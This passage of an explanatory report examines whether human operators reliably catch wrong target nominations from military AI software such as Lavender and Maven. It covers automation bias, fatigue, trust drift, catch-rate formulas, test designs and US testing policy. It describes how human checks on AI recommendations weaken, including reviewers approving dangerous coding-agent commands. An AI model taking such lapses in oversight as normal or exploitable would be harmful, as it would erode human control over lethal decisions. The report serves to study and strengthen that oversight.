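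Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated information too much and overlook signs that it is wrong. But he adds that CNN didn't report exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst may have trusted it too much, had no time to check, or lacked any other evidence about the cargo. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

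The chatbot misread a ship's cargo and the planned action was a boarding, so the case wasn't a target nomination in the sense used here. The error got past one person, but others stopped it before anyone acted. Nobody outside the military knows how many similar errors went unnoticed, so the case is weak evidence of how often such checks work.

### The dispute over human approval

Those who see human approval as a real safeguard can point to the ship and to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and didn't pass it on. Approval may also involve questions that target-recognition software doesn't answer. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy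 adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still divide an alliance or turn a local community against the forces that carried it out.

Critics reply that a person can give formal approval without contributing anything. B. said that he added "zero" value apart from the stamp of approval. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Summers also thinks that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants them to redesign it and agree in advance which judgements must stay with people.

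The dispute is about whether the person approving a target can see evidence independent of the software's conclusion, and has enough time and freedom to reject a nomination. Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision doesn't resolve it, because B., by his own account, also made a decision about each target. B. described superiors shouting for more targets, which would make it hard to reject one.

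According to the officers' testimony, approval of Lavender's junior targets was barely a check on whether a man was a militant. The public evidence from Iran is less conclusive. It shows serious failures around the approval process, but not what most operators saw or how often they refused to approve a target.

### No catch rate by shift or week

There is no published figure from either war for the share of wrong nominations that operators catch, whether overall or by hour of shift or week of use. The available accuracy figures are for the software. Known mistakes can't be used to estimate the share, because the public hears mainly about those that killed many people or were leaked, and is unlikely to hear about a wrong nomination that an operator rejected.

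Even without knowing whether each decision was right, a military could calculate an upper limit on its operators' catch rate from two figures:

catch rate ≤ share of all nominations rejected ÷ share of all nominations that are wrong

If a random sample showed that 10% of nominations were wrong and operators rejected 1% of everything they saw, they could have caught at most 10% of the errors, even if every rejection was correct. The Lavender sample provides an approximate error rate for one point in the war, but the IDF hasn't published how many nominations the officers rejected.

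## Why short tests overstate the catch rate, and what a longer test would need

Neither war has produced a published catch rate, so a military that wants one has to get it from tests. A short test will probably overstate the rate because it covers only the start of a watch, its operators are rested and know the test will end soon, and they usually see far more errors than they would in the field. Some of these biases are better documented than others, and the best-documented one may not be the largest.

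### Fresh operators with the end in sight

There is fairly good evidence that a half-hour test covers the part of a watch when people usually do best. In the slow version of the army drone simulation by Kelley and colleagues, soldiers' accuracy fell within the first 45 minutes and then levelled off. Response times across both versions followed a similar pattern, rising from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.28 seconds between minutes 30 and 45. The Florida students did worst on the tanks in their second hour. A half-hour test would have missed most of the decline in either experiment.

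How much a short test misses depends on how soon performance starts to decline. Kelley and colleagues cite research from 2007 in which performance on a very demanding task declined within five minutes. A half-hour test of a task like that would mostly measure performance after the decline began, so its catch rate might be about right. When experts set their own pace, as the mammogram readers did, their performance may not decline at all.

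One day may also be too short, since accuracy in the fast version of the army simulation fell significantly only on the second day. With so few soldiers, the drop could be chance, but a one-day test would have missed it.

People who know that a task is nearly over may make a last effort, as the Florida students seem to have done, and this raises the average most in short tests. Suppose accuracy is 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and 80% after that, as in the slow army version, but returns to 92% for the final 15. In a 45-minute test, the last effort raises the average from 87% to 91% and hides most of the decline. In an eight-hour watch, it adds less than half a point. The evidence for this effect is only moderate and comes mainly from the Florida experiment.

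Lack of sleep is a better-supported reason for caution, because the army soldiers were rested and the North American air defence operators' detection fell only on the midnight shift. Nobody has measured how much a poor night's sleep lowers the catch rate in target confirmation.

People probably also try harder when someone is watching them, but the evidence is weak. Mackworth's telephone call raised detection sharply. However, the testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands knew they were taking part in an evaluation, though not what it was testing, and still approved most of the dangerous commands. An operator who knows that a test counts missed errors will presumably look for errors.

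### Too many errors in the test

At 50 nominations an hour, a half-hour test contains 25 nominations. If 3% of nominations are wrong, more than four in five such tests will contain one error or none. A tester who wants a usable catch rate therefore has good reason to raise the share of errors. At 30%, the average test contains seven or eight errors.

But raising the share of errors also lowers the best criterion, which is:

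c = [ln(correct nominations ÷ wrong nominations) − ln K] ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and K is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong nomination than to reject a correct one. The table gives the catch rate of an operator with a d′ of 2 who always uses the best criterion.

| Share of nominations that are wrong | Catch rate if both mistakes are equally bad (K = 1) | Catch rate if accepting a wrong one is 32 times worse (K = 32) |
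|---|---|---|
| 30%, in the test | 72% | 99% |
| 3%, in the field | 23% | 84% |

The test overstates the catch rate by 49 points in one case and 15 in the other because the operator has less reason to suspect each nomination in the field. In both cases, the operator never gets tired and can tell wrong nominations from correct ones as well in the field as in the test.

Real people probably adjust less than this, because participants in the experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju changed their beliefs too little and Mackworth's danger-zone briefing had no effect. Testers can also partly correct the problem by reporting the false rejection rate. With K = 32, the operator rejects 62% of correct nominations in the test and 16% in the field, so a reader who saw the 62% would know that the 99% catch rate came from extreme suspicion.

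When errors are frequent, the operator also encounters the first one almost immediately. If 30% of nominations are wrong, there is a 97% chance of at least one error in the first ten. If 3% are wrong, the chance is 26%. Most errors in a test with a high error rate therefore reach operators who already know that the software fails.

In the life-support experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, about 20% of the Berlin students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis if it was the first they had met, compared with 4.5% if they had met one before. Suppose a test contains ten errors per person, and people miss the first at the higher rate and the other nine at the lower. The overall catch rate would be 94%, but the catch rate for first errors would be only 80%. This calculation relies on one fairly small experiment and assumes that people find out about the first error. The students did, because the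 alarm stayed red after a wrong repair.

In the training experiment by Bahner and colleagues, warning people about the software's mistakes had much less effect than having them experience those mistakes. Telling operators before a test that the software makes mistakes therefore probably inflates the catch rate less than showing them many mistakes.

### From a half-hour test to an eight-hour shift

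The slow version of the army simulation gives a rough idea of the size of these effects, if we treat its accuracy figures as catch rates. The average over the first two 15-minute blocks is (92% + 88%) ÷ 2, or 90%. Over two hours it is (92% + 88% + 6 × 80%) ÷ 8, or 82.5%. If accuracy stayed at 80% after the first half-hour, the average over the 32 blocks of an eight-hour shift would be 80.6%.

The last row of the table adds trust drift, by assuming that the operator checks only half of the nominations and accepts the rest:

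catch rate = share of nominations checked × catch rate among those checked

| Situation | Catch rate | Errors missed, of 30 in 1,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour test | 90% | 3 |
| Two-hour test | 82.5% | 5 |
| Eight-hour shift | 81% | 6 |
| Eight-hour shift, half of nominations checked | 40% | 18 |

The weakest assumption about tiredness is that the soldiers' task can stand in for target confirmation. The soldiers had no recommendation to accept or reject, and the researchers counted all correct responses, not only those to errors. Events also came nearly five times as often as nominations do at 50 an hour. The fast version showed no significant decline on the first day, and by those figures the half-hour test would have been about right.

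The plateau is also an assumption, because the soldiers worked at each pace for only two hours. If accuracy fell by another two percentage points every hour after the second, the eight-hour average would be about 75%, and the operator would miss seven errors instead of six. A break every two hours that completely restored detection would raise the average to 82.5%, and changing operators every half-hour would raise it to 90%.

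No study supports the figure of one half for checking, which only illustrates the effect of a drop that large. The nearest measurements are from students, who opened at least 92% of the necessary evidence in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues but only 60% of the relevant evidence in the one by Bahner and colleagues. These percentages aren't quite shares of nominations checked, but if they were, the operator would miss about 8 errors at 92% and 15 or 16 at 60%.

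The last row also assumes that errors are as common among the unchecked nominations as among the checked ones. An operator who skips the nominations that look safest might do better. If the unchecked half contained only a fifth of the errors, the operator would miss about 11.

Tiredness adds about three missed errors in this example. The fall in checking adds another 12, but there is no measurement of this larger effect.

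### Why a test could also make operators look worse

Tests can also understate how well a real operator would do. Kelley and colleagues trained their soldiers on the simulator for ten minutes, and few of the volunteers in other experiments had ever done the job they were simulating. A real operator may have months of practice. Skill would have to halve the operator's miss rate to bring the shift's six missed errors back down to three. That's possible, given how well experienced mammogram readers held up over a session, but nobody has shown it for target confirmation.

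The stakes also differ, since an operator who approves an attack on a friendly tank might kill somebody, while a student who does so in a simulation loses nothing. This probably affects how carefully people look. But the crews over the Bay of Biscay had every reason to care, and their detection still fell. Caring about the outcome probably helps more with the decision to check than with staying alert in the sixth hour.

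A second operator could catch many of the errors the first misses. If two operators independently check every nomination, each with the shift's catch rate of 81%, both will miss only about 4% of errors, or about one of the 30 in the example. If each independently checks a random half, both will miss about 11. If, in that case, the second operator simply agrees whenever the first has approved a nomination, the second check adds nothing and the pair misses 18. A test of one person working alone can't show which of these would happen.

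Real shifts may also include coffee and more breaks than the soldiers had. A unit that rotates its operators every half-hour might perform as well as a half-hour test suggests, or better if they are more skilled than the volunteers.

These advantages are most likely to outweigh the biases when skilled operators set their own pace, take real breaks, learn about their mistakes and get an independent second opinion. They are less likely to do so on a busy night shift with a growing queue. Skill and breaks can make up for a decline in detection among the nominations an operator examines, but not for errors in those the operator doesn't examine. An operator who checks half of the nominations will miss about 15 of 30 errors even if every check is perfect.

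### A test that could show the decline

A better test would have operators work full-length watches on several days, including some nights, with the sleep and breaks they would have in the field. Five eight-hour watches at 50 nominations an hour would give each operator 2,000 nominations. The testers would report the catch rate and the false rejection rate for each hour of the watch, since one average over the week would hide a decline.

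Errors would have to be about as rare as in the field, which makes an hourly catch rate hard to measure for one person. At 3%, an hour contains one or two errors. But 80 operators working five watches each would meet about 600 errors in any given hour of the watch, enough to measure the group's catch rate to within about three percentage points. (The true margin would be somewhat wider, because errors that the same person judges aren't independent.)

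To measure trust drift, some operators have to see a long run of correct nominations before their first error. During that run, testers can't measure a catch rate and can only record how much the operators verify. The test therefore needs two separate groups. One sees an error early and continues to see errors at the normal rate, while the other sees none until the last watch.

The hour of the first error also matters. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses had more experience of the aid than those who saw five, but had also been working for longer. Had they made more mistakes, the experiment couldn't have shown why. A longer test can avoid this by varying the watch and the hour separately, for example with 160 operators:

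| | First error in the second hour | First error in the seventh hour |
|---|---|---|
| First watch | 40 operators | 40 operators |
| Fifth watch | 40 operators | 40 operators |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of experience with the software, and comparing the columns shows the effect of time on task. Each comparison uses all 160 people, 80 on each side. The column comparison isolates time on task better in the fifth watch than in the first, because experience also grows during a watch. In the first watch, operators in the seventh hour have seen at least 300 correct nominations, while those in the second hour have seen as few as 50. By the fifth watch everyone has seen at least 1,650, so another 250 should change little.

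Operators will also be better at the job by the fifth watch, which could hide a fall in checking. To allow for this, testers could add a group that judges the same pictures and files without recommendations for four watches and gets the software only in the fifth.

The length of the correct run should depend on the real software's error rate. If one nomination in 1,000 is wrong, about 19% of operators would see 1,650 correct ones in a row. At a 3% error rate, practically none would, though a run that long could seem correct to operators who didn't notice the errors. For software like that, a late first error might come after 100 or 200 nominations.

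Several smaller precautions from the experiments would be worth copying or improving on:

- Every group should get the same set of first errors, and the testers should shuffle the other pictures and files between hours, so that a few hard ones don't look like a decline.
- Operators, like the Berlin students, shouldn't know when the test will really end.
- Operators should learn about their mistakes only as often as they would in the field, unlike the Berlin students with their red alarm.
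- Questions about trust should be rare. The Berlin students rated the aid before every half-hour block, and being asked so often whether they trusted it could have reminded them to check.

### Why it would take so many people

An operator can meet hundreds of errors but has only one first failure. To measure the catch rate for first failures, testers therefore have to count people instead of decisions. If the true rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of operators needed in each group is roughly:

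n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real one. For catch rates of 80% and 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80 operators per group.

| First-failure catch rates to tell apart | Operators per group |
|---|---|
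| 80% and 60% | About 80 |
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 84% and 76% | About 390 |

With 22 people per group, as in Berlin, a test would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%.

A test with 160 operators each working five eight-hour watches would take 6,400 hours of their time, enough to occupy eight teams the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell for a week. By comparison, Reichenbach and colleagues paid each of their 88 students €70, or about €6,000 altogether. The longer test isn't expensive by the standards of weapons programmes, but trained operators are scarce, and a commander in wartime is unlikely to lend out 160 of them.

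Testers can answer parts of the question with less effort. They can measure the decline within a watch with far fewer people, because each person can judge many errors. Several units could also give every new operator the same planned first error during training, record how long each had used the software by then, and pool the results. Planting known false nominations in live systems could provide more data, but would require safeguards.

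### What official rules ask for

The main US policy on such tests, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for rigorous verification of hardware and software and for "realistic" developmental and operational testing. The Pentagon issued this directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An official Department of Defense summary adds that a weapon system must have shown its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions".

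The policy clause sets no minimum length for a test and doesn't specify how rested the operators should be. It leaves the details to a separate section on testing. An eight-hour watch with tired operators and rare errors would be realistic, but a half-hour trial with real drone video, real weapons and alert soldiers could also look realistic to an engineer, even though it leaves out the conditions that make operators check less carefully.

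The 2023 wording is also slightly weaker than the earlier wording. Paul Scharre notes in a commentary published by the think tank CNAS (2023) that the older directive said these measures would "ensure" that systems met its requirements, while the new one says they will "provide sufficient confidence". For a catch rate, the newer wording is arguably more accurate, since no test can guarantee what an operator will do in the fortieth watch, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

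*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a more specific document that took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out the Department of Defense's procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A requirement to report catch rates by hour of the watch would fit naturally there.

The directive may not cover software that only proposes targets, because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition. If a program like Maven counts as an ordinary information system, the directive's requirement for realistic tests may not apply to it, even though its operators do the job that needs testing.

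On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new version seems to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The update could make tests shorter. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, noting the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asking what would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. His letter doesn't mention tiredness or trust, but full-length watches over several days would be an obvious cut if testing were compressed.

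*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a House proposal for guidelines on AI that supports target development or recommends engagements. The guidelines would cover a confirming operator's software more clearly than the directive does. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft goes further on testing. It would set test criteria and have the Pentagon's operational test office make sure that systems work as expected in "realistic operational environments". The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make it harder to run a test with 160 operators.

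The Senate draft would also create a database of failures and near misses and require systems to keep records of how they selected targets. If a wrong nomination that an operator rejected counted as a near miss, the database could provide some of the data needed to calculate a catch rate in real use. Someone would still have to find the errors that operators accepted, for example by re-examining a random sample of approved nominations. The draft would also have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects essential military skills, which is relevant to whether operators could still find an error without the software's help. In its July report, the Arms Control Association called the draft's chances of passing the full Congress uncertain.

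Better rules would help only if programmes followed them. A congressional watchdog found in October that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target-recognition systems.
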